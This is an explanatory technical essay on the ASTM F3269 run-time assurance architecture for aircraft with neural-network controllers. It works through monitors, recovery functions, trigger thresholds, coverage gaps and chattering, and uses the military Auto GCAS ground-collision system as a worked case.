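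ASTM's examples of this check are weaker than its definition. One tests whether a compass heading, sent as a 32-bit number that could exceed four billion, is between 0 and 360 degrees. The other tests for corrupted or late messages. Neither compares two measurements, so an altimeter frozen at 95 metres would pass both kinds of test because its reading is in range and arrives on time. Only a comparison with something else, such as the vertical speed, would reveal the fault.

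The network turns camera images into motor commands, which are also unassured. The commands go to the RTA switch and, if the monitor uses them, to the input manager as well. The draft that Nagarajan and colleagues described sent the commands straight to the monitor, but the working group was still debating the route when they wrote. In the published edition, the monitor's copy passes through the input manager, which checks it without hiding the network's behaviour. If the input manager changed an absurd throttle command into a reasonable one, the monitor could not detect the network's error.

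The safety monitor now compares the drone's height with the threshold. At 108 metres it selects the network. A few cycles later the drone reaches 110 metres, and the monitor selects the recovery function. The switch carries out this selection by passing on the conventional controller's commands instead of the network's. The controller ends the climb and brings the drone down a little. It may use only assured data from the input manager, so it cannot rely on the network's reading of the camera images. Once the drone is back below the threshold, the monitor may select the network again.

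| Signal | Route | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assured external data | Larger system to input manager | Assured |
| Unassured external data | Larger system to input manager | May be unassured |
| Complex function's output | Complex function to switch, and to input manager if monitored | Unassured |
| Monitor's inputs | Input manager to monitor | Assured |
| Recovery function's inputs | Input manager to recovery function | Assured |
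| Source selection | Monitor to switch | Assured |
| Recovery function's output | Recovery function to switch | Assured |
| RTA output | Switch to larger system | Bounded by the RTA system |

Unassured commands reach the motors for almost the whole flight. The RTA components in this architecture switch between two command sources but never correct a command, and a bad command can take effect before they switch to the other source.

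Data from a cheap sensor count as assured once they pass the input manager's checks, so the whole arrangement depends on how good those checks are. A check that compares two sensors, for example, can miss a fault they share.

### The main requirements

The 2021 edition contains 32 numbered requirements for the RTA system and its four kinds of component. ASTM uses "shall" for what a designer must do to comply, "should" for recommendations and "may" for options.

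The switch must have exactly one source of output at all times. Without a source, the motors would have no commands, and two sources might send them contradictory ones. The monitor must therefore send exactly one selection at any moment. The switch may take selections only from the monitor, so a complex function cannot reselect itself.

Designers must also prevent harmful transients when the source changes. Suppose the network is holding the drone against a strong crosswind by running one pair of motors harder than the other. If the conventional controller starts from equal power, the drone lurches sideways when control switches, possibly towards the boundary it was meant to avoid. A common remedy is to start the new controller from the current motor settings and let it move away from them smoothly. ASTM specifies the result and leaves the method to the designer, but it requires the recovery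 function to have an output available when the monitor selects it, so a controller that needs several seconds to start up would not comply.

ASTM also requires designers to detect and handle failures of the RTA components, again without specifying how. For example, a monitor program that hangs may raise no alarm. If it last selected the network, the network keeps flying the aircraft unmonitored, and everything looks normal from outside. A separate timer that expects a regular signal from the monitor can reveal the failure. If a recovery function cannot produce an output, the standard says it "should" notify the monitor. This item has a requirement number, but the word "should" makes it a recommendation. A designer who does not follow it must still find another way to detect the failure.

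The monitor must support three transitions:

- from the complex function to a recovery function, as when the drone reaches 110 metres;
- from one recovery function to another, as when the conventional controller cannot stop the climb and the monitor selects a parachute;
- from a recovery function back to the complex function, once the danger has passed.

The transition between recovery functions appears to be a late addition. Nagarajan and colleagues reported that the working group had discussed it but left it out of the component requirements because the group considered such guidance too prescriptive. The published edition makes it mandatory and, where there are several recovery functions, requires the monitor to have a priority scheme for choosing among those that are working and suited to the situation.

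The 2021 requirement for a transition back to the complex function is harder to reconcile with some designs. ASTM's 2017 edition distinguished temporary recovery, after which the complex function resumes, from terminal recovery, which lasts until the flight ends. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies terminal recovery controllers, which are emergency systems that reduce the vehicle's kinetic energy, ideally until it stops safely. The paper points out that the monitor can then switch only one way. Read literally, the 2021 requirement would rule out such a monitor. But ASTM accepts, in its advice on recovery functions, that reactivating the complex function may be impossible or undesirable, and it expects users to tailor the architecture. An applicant whose only recovery function is a parachute would have to rely on that flexibility.

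### Watching the commands or watching the aircraft

A designer can have the monitor check the complex function's output, the behaviour of the larger system, or both. ASTM also allows it to check the switch's output, which includes commands from any active recovery function.

A monitor that checks the network's commands can react before the aircraft does. If the network commands a full-power descent at a height of ten metres, the monitor can reject the command while the drone is still level. The monitor needs a rule that separates acceptable commands from dangerous ones, but a series of commands can be dangerous even if each one satisfies the rule. For example, if the monitor rejects any climb command above five metres a second, the network can still command a climb of one metre a second for two minutes, which takes the drone 120 metres higher. Such a monitor also misses dangers that do not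 come from the commands, such as a gust that carries the drone over the geofence or a motor that loses power.

A monitor that checks height, speed and position catches these cases regardless of why the drone is approaching the limit. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that designers can use this variant without monitoring the complex function at all, and they list flight time, cruising height, speed and area of operation among the limits it could enforce. Not having to monitor the function is a great advantage when it is a neural network, because nobody has to specify what a good command looks like.

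The disadvantage is that the monitor detects a fault only through its physical effects. If the network freezes and repeats its last command during a long straight leg, the drone stays on course and the monitor detects nothing until the drone fails to turn. This need not be dangerous if the threshold leaves enough room for recovery, but an operator might have preferred to know earlier. Some harmful commands also do not affect the quantities the monitor measures. For example, a drone may be at the right height and speed when it drops its parcel on a motorway. Because the monitor cannot identify the cause of a deviation, it may also switch from a network that is handling a gust well to a simpler controller that handles it less well.

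The two kinds of monitor also differ after the switch. A monitor that reads the network's output can keep checking whether the commands have become sensible again while the recovery function flies. A monitor that measures only the aircraft's behaviour can't check this, because that behaviour now results from the recovery function. When the drone returns below 110 metres, this shows that the conventional controller works, but the network may still be commanding a climb.

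Combining the two variants covers more failures but requires a larger monitor. Hook and colleagues planned to have their monitor observe both the sensor readings entering the autopilot and the commands leaving it.

The monitor has to remain outside the complex function, whatever it watches. Fenn and colleagues describe the temptation to treat a network, its supporting software and its monitor as a single unit with a single level of assurance. If the unit gets the network's low level, the monitor is no more trustworthy than the network. If it gets the monitor's high level, the designer must produce the evidence about the network that run-time assurance was meant to make unnecessary.

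### Several monitors and one decision

One monitor rarely covers everything. The drone needs one for the ceiling, another for the geofence and perhaps a third for obstacles, and each may call for a different response. ASTM treats these as subfunctions of a single safety monitor. They may use different methods and measurements, and designers may use them to cover more situations or to get several assessments of the same situation. Nagarajan and colleagues mention voting among monitors as the simple case.

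Two subfunctions can make recommendations that are each reasonable but conflict. If the drone is at 108 metres and heading for a crane that rises to 115, the obstacle monitor recommends a climb, while the ceiling monitor recommends a descent because the drone is about to pass 110. The motors cannot carry out both, so ASTM requires an arbitrator, a part of the safety monitor that selects one source for the switch based on all the recommendations.

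ASTM suggests choosing the recovery function whose outcome carries the lowest risk. Here the arbitrator would probably choose the climb, since passing 110 metres does less harm than hitting a crane and still leaves a margin below the 120-metre ceiling. If the crane reached 130 metres, a climb over it would exceed the ceiling, and ASTM defines any crossing of the predefined bounds as a failure of the RTA system. Whatever its priority list, the arbitrator could then only choose between failures, unless the designer had provided a recovery function that satisfies both monitors, such as a level turn.

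The working group placed the arbitrator in the monitor, although some designers would put it in the switch. Keeping it in the monitor means the switch receives a single unambiguous instruction, so the switch is very simple to verify. The arbitrator is harder to verify because it has to be correct for every combination of recommendations, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Three monitors that can each make no recommendation or recommend one of two manoeuvres produce 27 combinations. Nagarajan and colleagues trace some of the requirements to NASA's Traveler project, where engineers built an aircraft architecture with several monitors and later proposed a risk-based scheme for settling conflicts. They also say that arbitration needs more research.

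An aircraft may also carry several complete RTA systems. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the architecture as composable, meaning that if a function breaks down into three subsystems, designers can give each its own monitor, switch and recovery function, and put another set around the whole function. ASTM requires that the systems not contend to output the same data.

Suppose one team fits the drone with an RTA system for the ceiling and another team fits one for the geofence, each with its own switch connected to the motors. Each switch satisfies the one-source rule, but the motors receive two sets of commands, and there is no arbitrator above the two monitors to decide between them. The teams would have to merge their systems into one, with two monitoring subfunctions and a common switch.

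RTA systems can conflict even when their outputs are separate. For example, an airplane might have one RTA system for the engine and another for the flight path. The engine's recovery function could reduce power to prevent overheating just when the flight-path recovery function needs full power to clear a ridge. The two systems satisfy ASTM's condition because they send different data to different equipment, yet each recovery function can prevent the other from working. The designer has to find such cases in the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

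### A learned autopilot and a cargo drone

The standard's appendices include two examples whose recovery functions are near opposite extremes. Mike Vukas, an FAA software specialist, contributed one of them, an autopilot for a piloted airplane that keeps learning in flight. Last month's test flights covered an earlier version of the autopilot, and a developer cannot repeat the tests after every flight. But the limits on bank angle and airspeed stay the same however much the autopilot learns.

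Suppose that the autopilot has gradually learned to fly tighter turns and rolls the airplane towards a bank of 70 degrees. The monitor detects that the bank angle has passed its threshold, and the switch transfers control to an assured recovery function, which rolls the wings level and continues flying. The pilot is a second recovery function, and can disengage the autopilot or take hold of the yoke.

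A monitor triggers the automatic recovery at a threshold that engineers chose in advance, whereas the pilot decides when to use the manual recovery. The pilot can therefore respond to things that no monitor was written for, such as a strange smell or an instruction from air traffic control. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the learned autopilot also protects the pilot from leaving the safe flight envelope, but designers cannot rely on that protection because it comes from the unassured component.

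Christoph Torens contributed the German Aerospace Center's example, a feasibility study for carrying cargo at low altitude over unpopulated land. The monitor enforces a geofence, and the recovery function ends the flight. No one is on board and few people are below, so losing the aircraft is acceptable as long as it does not come down in a populated area. ASTM defines a safe state as one in which the larger system is within acceptable limits, so a crash in an empty field can count as a safe state.

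The designer of the learned autopilot has to assure a recovery function that can fly a passenger-carrying airplane from any attitude in which the monitor may act, along with the sensors that function requires. The designer of the cargo drone has to assure a reliable position, a correct map and a termination mechanism that works once. The drone never returns control to the complex function, so its designer need not work out when to do so. But the operator loses the drone and its cargo if the monitor raises a false alarm, whereas a false alarm in the piloted airplane leads to a few seconds of level flight.

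The cargo drone can rely on ending the flight because it flies over empty land, where the risk is low. Over a city, ending the flight would cause the harm that the monitor is supposed to prevent. The developers used SORA, a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, that scales the requirements to the risk of a particular operation.

### A person as complex function or recovery function

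ASTM allows a human to take either role. Its appendix on automatic ground collision avoidance treats the pilot as the complex function. The pilot flies nearly all the time, and an assured autopilot takes over near the ground, then returns control once the flight path is clear of nearby terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) likewise counts a human controller among the "black boxes" that run-time assurance can bound, and notes that the ground-collision system contains no machine learning. The architecture's main operational success has thus been with a human pilot as the complex function.

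Hook and colleagues put the pilot on the other side. In their design for small airplanes, the pilot is the only recovery function, and the argument for its safety has four steps:

1. The pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft and has the training and licence for it.
2. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
3. The monitor will not let the autopilot operate when the aircraft is already in an unsafe condition.
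4. If the aircraft is heading for such a condition, the monitor disengages the autopilot early enough for the pilot to recover.

The last step matters most, because it depends on how quickly a person who was not flying can understand the situation and react. Hook and colleagues suggest a parachute for cases where the pilot could not recover.

Their early flight tests showed one way this can go wrong. They deliberately fed unreliable position data to a small drone's autopilot. A monitor compared each position with the previous one and transferred control to a human pilot when the jump was too large. The switching worked, but it happened several times in every flight and became so routine that it was sometimes unclear who was in control. After experimenting with delayed alerts, the team concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and forceful signal. Similarly, in Air Force tests of ground collision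 avoidance, pilots believed they had flown a recovery themselves until the recordings showed that the system had started it just before them. The drone trials were limited and the confusion was unexpected, so they do not measure how often it would occur. They do suggest that the pilot must know which source is in control, even when the switch correctly selects "exactly one source".

The pilot's licence also counts for more in one role than in the other. For Hook and colleagues, training and a licence make the pilot the certified backup to an uncertified autopilot. ASTM's ground-collision appendix calls the licensed pilot an unassured function, and a footnote explains that a licence is a form of pedigree that does not fully address how people fail. Pilots become disoriented or lose consciousness, and this may happen just when they are needed as the backup. If a licence does not make the pilot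 assured in one role, it is hard to see why it should in the other. The learned-autopilot example avoids most of this difficulty by using an automatic recovery function before relying on the pilot.

### What ASTM leaves to the designer

A designer uses F3269 to derive requirements for the particular aircraft, writes them into the specification of the larger system, and then shows by accepted engineering methods that the design meets them. The standard has no test that a finished monitor must pass, so two teams can build very different monitors that both comply.

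ASTM gives no method for building the safety monitor. The monitor must detect behaviour which indicates that the larger system will leave its safe state, and the designer should define an acceptable rate of false alarms. ASTM does not specify how to predict an aircraft's future state in gusty wind, or with what certainty. Nagarajan and colleagues confirm that the working group kept implementation out of its scope, and they refer readers to the 2013 Air Force study for the mathematics. Designers can easily fill this gap for a height limit. Where the safe limit is hard to write down, as for many perception tasks, they face the same shortage of specifications that made the learned component hard to verify.

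Hardware and software integration is also out of scope, and it is a stage where the monitor can easily lose its independence from the neural network. The two may be separate programs on the architecture diagram and still share a processor, memory or power supply. If the network takes up all the processor's time, the monitor stops running when it is most needed. Clark and colleagues had already warned that adding monitoring software affects the timing of everything around it, including communication between redundant flight computers. ASTM recommends partitioning, which keeps programs from interfering with one another, but leaves the details to other standards.

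The guarantees hold only within the RTA system's coverage, which is the set of operating points where both a working monitor and a working recovery function exist. ASTM requires designers to ensure that the system is used only within its coverage, and operation outside it is beyond the standard's scope. Compliance therefore does not protect an aircraft that leaves its coverage because of a storm or a damaged wing.

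These gaps make some claims for the architecture look too strong. In *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, a 2020 set of slides from Collins Aerospace, the learned component replaces F3269's complex function. The slides say that the component may still contain surprises, but that the architecture ensures they do not affect safety. That is true only of surprises that a monitor can recognise and a recovery function can undo, and someone has to show which ones these are for each project.

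ASTM warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. A badly trained network would trigger the recovery function repeatedly, and each time the monitor, the switch and the recovery function would all have to work. Hook and colleagues also favor careful design because the complex function need not be a complete black box, and evidence that it performs well under stated conditions strengthens the case for the whole system.

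The warning is only a "should", so a designer can ignore it and still comply. The 2017 edition had a more practical version, which said that repeated activation of a recovery function during a single mission may be a sign that the complex function is not performing properly. An operator could apply that test by counting activations, but the 2021 edition omits it.

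## Safe bounds, trigger thresholds and coverage

F3269 requires a designer to set two limits for each hazard: one that the aircraft must never cross, and an earlier one at which the monitor acts. The first and third premises of the argument for run-time assurance depend on these limits. The first is that designers can express dangerous outcomes as limits on measurable quantities, and the third is that a recovery function works from every state in which the monitor may act.

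### Bounds, regions and the four scenarios

For the parcel drone, the 120-metre ceiling is a predefined bound and 110 metres is the trigger threshold. Below 110 metres the drone is in what ASTM calls the nominal region, where the neural network flies it. Between 110 and 120 metres it is in the recovery region, where the conventional controller flies it. If the drone goes above 120 metres, the RTA system has failed.

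ASTM defines a safe state as one within acceptable limits, and predefined bounds as the limits that keep the system in a safe state. These definitions are circular, so a designer cannot use them to decide how high the drone's ceiling should be. The ceiling has to come from aviation rules or from a study of what else flies in the area. If the drone hits a helicopter at 100 metres without crossing a bound, the RTA system has not failed under ASTM's definition. A monitor can therefore work perfectly and still not prevent an accident if its bounds are wrong or leave out a hazard.

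The standard describes four ways a flight can go:

- **No intervention.** The drone climbs to 105 metres and levels off. The network stays in control throughout.
- **Recovery and return.** The drone reaches 110 metres and the conventional controller takes over. Momentum carries the drone to 113 metres before it descends. Once it is back in the nominal region, the network resumes.
- **Recovery without return.** The controller stops the climb but, in a strong updraught, can only hold the drone at 114 metres. Alternatively, the network goes on demanding a climb. The controller stays in charge, and ASTM counts this as safe operation. The battery still runs down, so the designer has to provide a way to land from there.
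- **Failure.** The updraught is stronger than the controller can counter, and the drone passes 120 metres.

ASTM allows for the aircraft leaving the nominal region and crossing the bound in the same time step. If the threshold were one metre below the ceiling and the monitor read the height once a second, a drone climbing at five metres a second could cross both limits between two readings, before the controller could act. The recovery region has to be deeper than the distance the aircraft can cover before the recovery takes effect.

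ASTM also recommends estimating, during normal flight, when the aircraft might reach each limit. A drone climbing through 90 metres at five metres a second would reach the threshold in four seconds and the ceiling in six. The monitor could use those four seconds to start a slow recovery function.

### Finding the gaps in coverage

A threshold is useful only where a monitor can detect that the aircraft has reached it and a recovery function can respond. To find out where this is true, ASTM has the designer list the operating points at which the larger system is expected to operate, including abnormal ones. For each recovery function, the designer works out the set of points at which design-time evidence shows that it can keep the system safe. For each monitor, the designer works out the set at which similar evidence shows that it can detect misbehaviour. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the recovery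 functions' sets and M₁, M₂ and so on are the monitors' sets, the RTA coverage C is

C = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

The union (∪) of two sets contains every point in at least one of them, and their intersection (∩) contains only the points in both. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest describing the points in whatever dimensions suit the function, such as speed, control authority, field of view or sensor range.

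A made-up version of the parcel drone has one monitor and two recovery functions, a conventional controller and a parachute. The monitor and the controller both need a satellite position, and the controller also needs all four motors. The parachute needs neither, but it needs 40 metres of height to open.

| Operating point | Monitor | Controller | Parachute | In coverage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At 80 m, everything working | yes | yes | yes | yes |
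| 2. At 80 m, satellite signal lost | no | no | yes | no |
| 3. At 20 m, everything working | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4. At 20 m, satellite signal lost | no | no | no | no |
| 5. At 80 m, one motor failed | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 6. At 20 m, one motor failed | yes | no | no | no |

The recovery functions together cover points 1, 2, 3 and 5, and the monitor covers 1, 3, 5 and 6. Only 1, 3 and 5 are in both sets.

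Nagarajan and colleagues suggest either closing a gap with another monitor or recovery function, or forbidding operation there. At point 2 the drone has a working parachute but nothing to trigger it. A second monitor, using a pressure altimeter and motion sensors, could close this gap for a short time after the satellite signal disappears. Point 4 would also need a new recovery function, perhaps a controller that lands the drone straight down without a satellite position. Or the operator could keep the drone away from streets where tall buildings block the signal. This would avoid the most predictable cause of both gaps, but the operator would lose some customers.

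Forbidding operation does not work for point 6, because every delivery passes through a height of 20 metres and a motor may fail there. The only way to forbid the point is to forbid deliveries. The designer has to add something, such as two more motors, so that the controller can land the drone after one fails. In general, prohibitions can keep operators away from certain places, weather and manoeuvres, but they cannot prevent faults.

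ASTM notes that coverage can consist of disconnected sets. If a drone's parachute works only above 40 metres and its special landing controller only below 15, the drone has to descend through 25 metres without protection. A requirement to operate only within coverage would rule out this flight.

The formula also checks only that some monitor and some recovery function each work at a point, not that they work together. Suppose a monitor detects an approaching geofence ten metres before the boundary, and the only available recovery function is a parachute that drifts 60 metres in the wind. Each may pass its own test at that point, yet the drone lands outside the fence. Nagarajan and colleagues set a stricter condition: the monitor must be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery function. To apply this, a designer would count a point only if it is in both Rᵢ and Mⱼ for some pair in which monitor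 j acts early enough for recovery function i.

A real aircraft has far more than six operating points. Ten values each of speed, height, descent angle, bank, weight and wind give a million combinations, and the values in between are still untested. Designers of monitors for flight controllers therefore use reachability analysis and safety filters.

### How early the monitor has to act

Suppose a neural network flies a small aircraft at 50 metres a second over flat ground, and the aircraft must stay at least 50 metres above it. The recovery function pulls the nose up until the aircraft is level. In this example, the delays that the designer has to quantify add up to 0.7 seconds before the aircraft begins to pull up:

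- 0.1 seconds to obtain a height reading;
- 0.2 seconds to confirm it with two more readings;
- 0.1 seconds to select the recovery function and switch to it;
- 0.3 seconds for the control surfaces and the aircraft to respond.

During this delay the aircraft continues along its sloping path. If its speed is v, its descent angle is γ and the delay is t, it loses v sin γ × t in height. It then follows an arc of a circle until it is level. An aircraft with acceleration a at right angles to its path flies a circle of radius v²/a. If the net acceleration is a constant 1 g, the radius is v²/g, or about 255 metres here. (The wings must also support the aircraft's weight, so a passenger would feel about 2 g.) The lowest point of the arc is (v²/g)(1 − cos γ) below its start. The total height lost is therefore

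h = v sin γ × t + (v²/g)(1 − cos γ).

| Descent angle | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total | Latest safe trigger height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 6 m | 4 m | 10 m | 60 m |
| 20° | 12 m | 15 m | 27 m | 77 m |
| 30° | 17.5 m | 34 m | 52 m | 102 m |
| 45° | 25 m | 75 m | 99 m | 149 m |

No single trigger height suits all of these descents. With a trigger fixed at 60 metres, a 30-degree descent ends about eight metres above the ground, far below the 50-metre bound, while a trigger fixed at 102 metres makes the monitor take over from a network that is flying level and safely at 90. The monitor therefore has to keep recalculating the threshold as the descent angle changes, making it what ASTM calls a dynamic threshold.

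Speed affects the height needed even more than descent angle does. Doubling the speed to 100 metres a second doubles the height lost during the delay and quadruples the height lost in the pull-up, so a 30-degree descent needs about 172 metres instead of 52.

Flying more slowly can increase the height lost in a pull-up, however, because a wing produces less lift at low speed. Suppose this aircraft stalls in level flight at 30 metres a second. At 35, its wings can lift at most 1.36 times its weight, so it cannot achieve a net 1 g. Even if it pulls up as hard as it can, it loses about 52 metres from a 30-degree descent, as much as it would at 50 metres a second. At 32 metres a second it loses about 82 metres. Ice or extra cargo raises the stalling speed and increases the loss further. The third premise can therefore fail at the slow end of the speed range, where a threshold based only on the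 simple formula would appear to leave the most margin.

The formula also assumes that the descent angle stays constant during the delay. But the network still controls the aircraft for the first 0.4 seconds, and the argument for run-time assurance is supposed to hold whatever the network commands. If the network pushes the nose down at a net 1 g during that time, a 30-degree descent steepens to about 34.5 degrees, and the total loss rises from 52 to 64 metres.

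Sensor errors raise the trigger height further. Suppose the altimeter may read five metres too high, the measured speed may be two metres a second too low and the measured descent angle may be two degrees too shallow. If all three errors coincide with the worst command from the network, the aircraft needs about 80 metres to recover from a measured 30-degree descent, and the trigger height rises from 102 metres to 130. ASTM recommends safety margins of this kind, and warns that limits that change in flight may be imprecise, so they also need a margin.

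### False alarms and chattering

A false alarm occurs when the monitor disengages a complex function that would have stayed within the bounds. Each allowance for delay, bad commands or sensor error makes false alarms more likely. In the 30-degree descent, the monitor now takes over at 130 metres. If the network had been about to pull up at 120 metres, the aircraft would have levelled off at about 86 metres, well above the bound, but the monitor cannot predict that pull-up. ASTM expects the designer to put an acceptable false-alarm rate in the specification, and the acceptable rate depends on how the recovery function affects the flight.

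Random errors in a sensor can also set off the monitor. Suppose the aircraft flies level four metres above its current trigger height, the altimeter's random error has a standard deviation of two metres, and the monitor takes ten readings a second. About 2.3 per cent of readings will be at least four metres too low. If one such reading triggers a recovery, a false alarm occurs roughly every four or five seconds. If the monitor requires three in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms occur less than once every two hours on average.

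This improvement requires the 0.2 seconds allowed for confirmation in the delay budget, during which an aircraft in a 30-degree descent loses five metres of height. It would be smaller in practice, because a real altimeter that reads low at one moment will often still read low a tenth of a second later.

Chattering is rapid switching between the complex function and the recovery function. If the parcel drone's network commands a climb whenever it has control, the conventional controller takes over at 110 metres and starts a descent. Once the drone is just below 110 metres, the network regains control and the climb resumes. With a single threshold for both switches, control could switch several times a second. Each switch may jolt the aircraft, and rapid alternation between two controllers can make it unstable even if each keeps it stable on its own. Nagarajan and colleagues list stable switching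 and chattering among the engineering problems a designer must solve before allowing control to return to the complex function.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different limits for taking control and giving it back. The controller might take over at 110 metres and return control only at 105. If the network then climbs at two metres a second, it takes 2.5 seconds to reach the threshold again. The switching is slower but continues, because the network is still faulty. A designer can also set a minimum time before control returns, or have the recovery function keep control after, say, the third activation and land the drone. In ASTM's terms, this last option changes recovery and return into recovery without return.

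### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force uses the same logic over real terrain in its automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which protects pilots who are about to fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These accidents account for 26 per cent of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014.

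The altitude at which the F-16's automatic recovery begins changes throughout the flight to keep the aircraft out of a buffer zone above the ground, as Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains. The software combines precise navigation, the aircraft's performance and a stored digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Edwards Air Force Base, the recovery begins the instant the predicted trajectory touches the terrain profile. An autopilot then rolls the aircraft abruptly upright and pulls a nominal 5 g until the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain.

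In F3269's terms, the edge of the buffer zone is the predefined bound and the trigger threshold is dynamic. A map also lets the monitor account for rising terrain ahead, which the flat-ground formula ignores. If an aircraft were flying level towards a mountain, a monitor that measured only the height directly below it would react too late.

The F-22 uses a simpler bound, a minimum altitude, or floor, set by the pilot. Even with a fixed floor, the height at which the system acts has to vary. On 2 March 2021, an F-22 pilot lost sight of another aircraft in a practice dogfight over the Pacific and entered a steep dive while searching for it. The system took over at 4,520 feet, with the aircraft 42 degrees nose-down and travelling at about 800 miles an hour. The aircraft descended another 2,790 feet (about 850 metres), to within 1,730 feet of the water.

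The pull-up formula gives a similar result. In a 5 g pull, about 1 g supports the aircraft's weight and the other 4 g curves the flight path. At that speed and angle, the arc alone uses about 840 metres of altitude. The close match is partly luck, because the 5 g figure is for the F-16 and the reported speed is rounded, but the calculation still shows why a fast jet must start recovering so high.

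The F-22's attitude can add to the delay. In June 2020, a disoriented pilot in cloud over Alaska banked the aircraft to 135 degrees, leaving it partly upside down. Pulling back on the stick then would have steepened the dive, so the recovery function had to roll the aircraft first, while it was still losing height. The system acted at 13,520 feet above sea level, and the recovery ended about 2,600 feet above the ground.

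A late trigger also reduces false alarms. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists two of the design requirements, that the system should activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground and that it must then prevent the collision. According to Edwards, the designers also wanted it not to interfere with strafing attacks and low-level flight, in which pilots deliberately dive towards the ground or fly close to it. The system waits until almost the last moment at which a 5 g recovery would still work, which leaves competent pilots time to pull up on their own. Such a late trigger is safe only if the map, navigation and aircraft model are accurate, because it leaves little margin for error.

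The rule for returning control helps prevent chattering. Because the F-16's recovery continues until the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has to start a new dive before the system can trigger again.

The pilot can also end the recovery at any time, which departs from F3269's general architecture. The standard allows the switch to take selections only from the monitor, but here the pilot, who is the complex function, can override the monitor. The exception makes sense for a conscious pilot who has seen something missing from the map, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a recovery that would have saved the aircraft. Giving a neural network the same power would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

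### The record of saves and nuisance activations

The latest dated official count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Lockheed Martin also counts 12 F-16s, with 13 pilots aboard. The F-22 has one seat, so the two counts together imply 16 pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower total of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots.

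The disagreement is partly about what counts as a save. Popular Science found that the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with all three F-22s, while Lockheed Martin accepted only the one in Alaska, based on an internal Defense Department analysis. In one disputed case in 2016, a disoriented pilot over the Gulf of Mexico was descending at 9,400 feet a minute towards a 1,000-foot floor. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet and the pilot recovered without the autopilot. The Safety Center judged that without the alert, the pilot would probably have gone through the floor or hit the water.

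To call an activation a save, someone has to judge what the pilot would have done without it. Investigators have better evidence for the F-16 than for the F-22, because Lockheed Martin can analyse data from F-16 activations in a way that it could not for the three F-22 incidents. Some cases are clear. Fighter Sweep describes a student who lost consciousness in an F-16 at about 17,000 feet. The system began its recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and full recovery. Without the system, the aircraft could have hit the ground in about 15 seconds from 17,000 feet. The Aviationist puts the average incapacitation at 12 seconds, followed by another 15 seconds of recovery, so such a pilot may have no chance of responding to a warning.

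The number of saves doesn't measure how often the system fails when a pilot needs it. The Air Force Research Laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 accidents of this type, but doesn't explain the figure. The Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that tests which ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, with no failures. If those recoveries had been a random sample of real emergencies, we could be 95 per cent confident that the system fails in fewer than about one in 560 activations. But they were planned tests, so they are weaker evidence about situations the testers did not think of.

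Much less is public about nuisance activations, in which the system takes over although the pilot has the situation under control. Neither the Air Force's nor Lockheed Martin's public accounts of the saves give a rate. Pilots initially resisted the system because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US federal employees. The first save, a few weeks after installation, changed many minds. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed several current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. This suggests that nuisance activations are rare enough for pilots to tolerate, but the opinions of a few pilots are not enough to establish the false-alarm rate that ASTM wants in a specification. Calculating it would require judging, for every activation, whether the pilot would have recovered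 anyway, and the experts could not agree on this for two of the three F-22 incidents.

Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that in US Navy tests, one squadron flew 16 flights over flat desert and mountains to check that a related system for older F/A-18 Hornets did not activate falsely. Another squadron made 32 flights to test the system's response to various dives. The Navy completed the evaluation and planned to introduce the system in 2026, but the article gives no count of false activations. The Navy is also due to begin installing automatic ground collision avoidance on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

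The F-16's record supports the first and third premises under favourable conditions. The terrain is fixed and mapped, a collision with it can be predicted from geometry, and a fighter can pull 5 g. A slow aircraft with weak engines has fewer escape manoeuvres, and maps don't show moving obstacles.

### Hazards that are hard to write as a limit

The first premise is weakest where a dangerous flight and a safe one produce the same measurements. Suppose a neural network using a camera to land the 50-metre-a-second aircraft mistakes a taxiway beside the runway for the runway. The aircraft follows a smooth three-degree path, sinking at about 2.6 metres a second with its wings level. Its speed, attitude and rate of descent are the same as in a good landing, so limits on them would not detect the mistake. The bound of 50 metres above the ground would not detect it either, because the designer has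 to suspend that bound for every landing.

A designer can turn this particular hazard into a limit by giving the monitor a surveyed map of the airport and an assured satellite position. The monitor could then require the aircraft to stay within 20 metres of the line through the centre of the runway during the last part of the approach. If the taxiway is 150 metres to one side, an aircraft approaching it breaks the limit long before landing. The recovery function would be a go-around, in which the aircraft climbs away and tries again.

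This works only where the map and the satellite position are available. One reason to land by camera is to be able to land without them, at an unsurveyed site or when the satellite signal is jammed, and the monitor then has nothing to compare with the network's path. Even at a surveyed airport, the limit does not protect against a maintenance vehicle on the correct runway, because the aircraft's position and speed are correct and the vehicle is visible only in the camera image.

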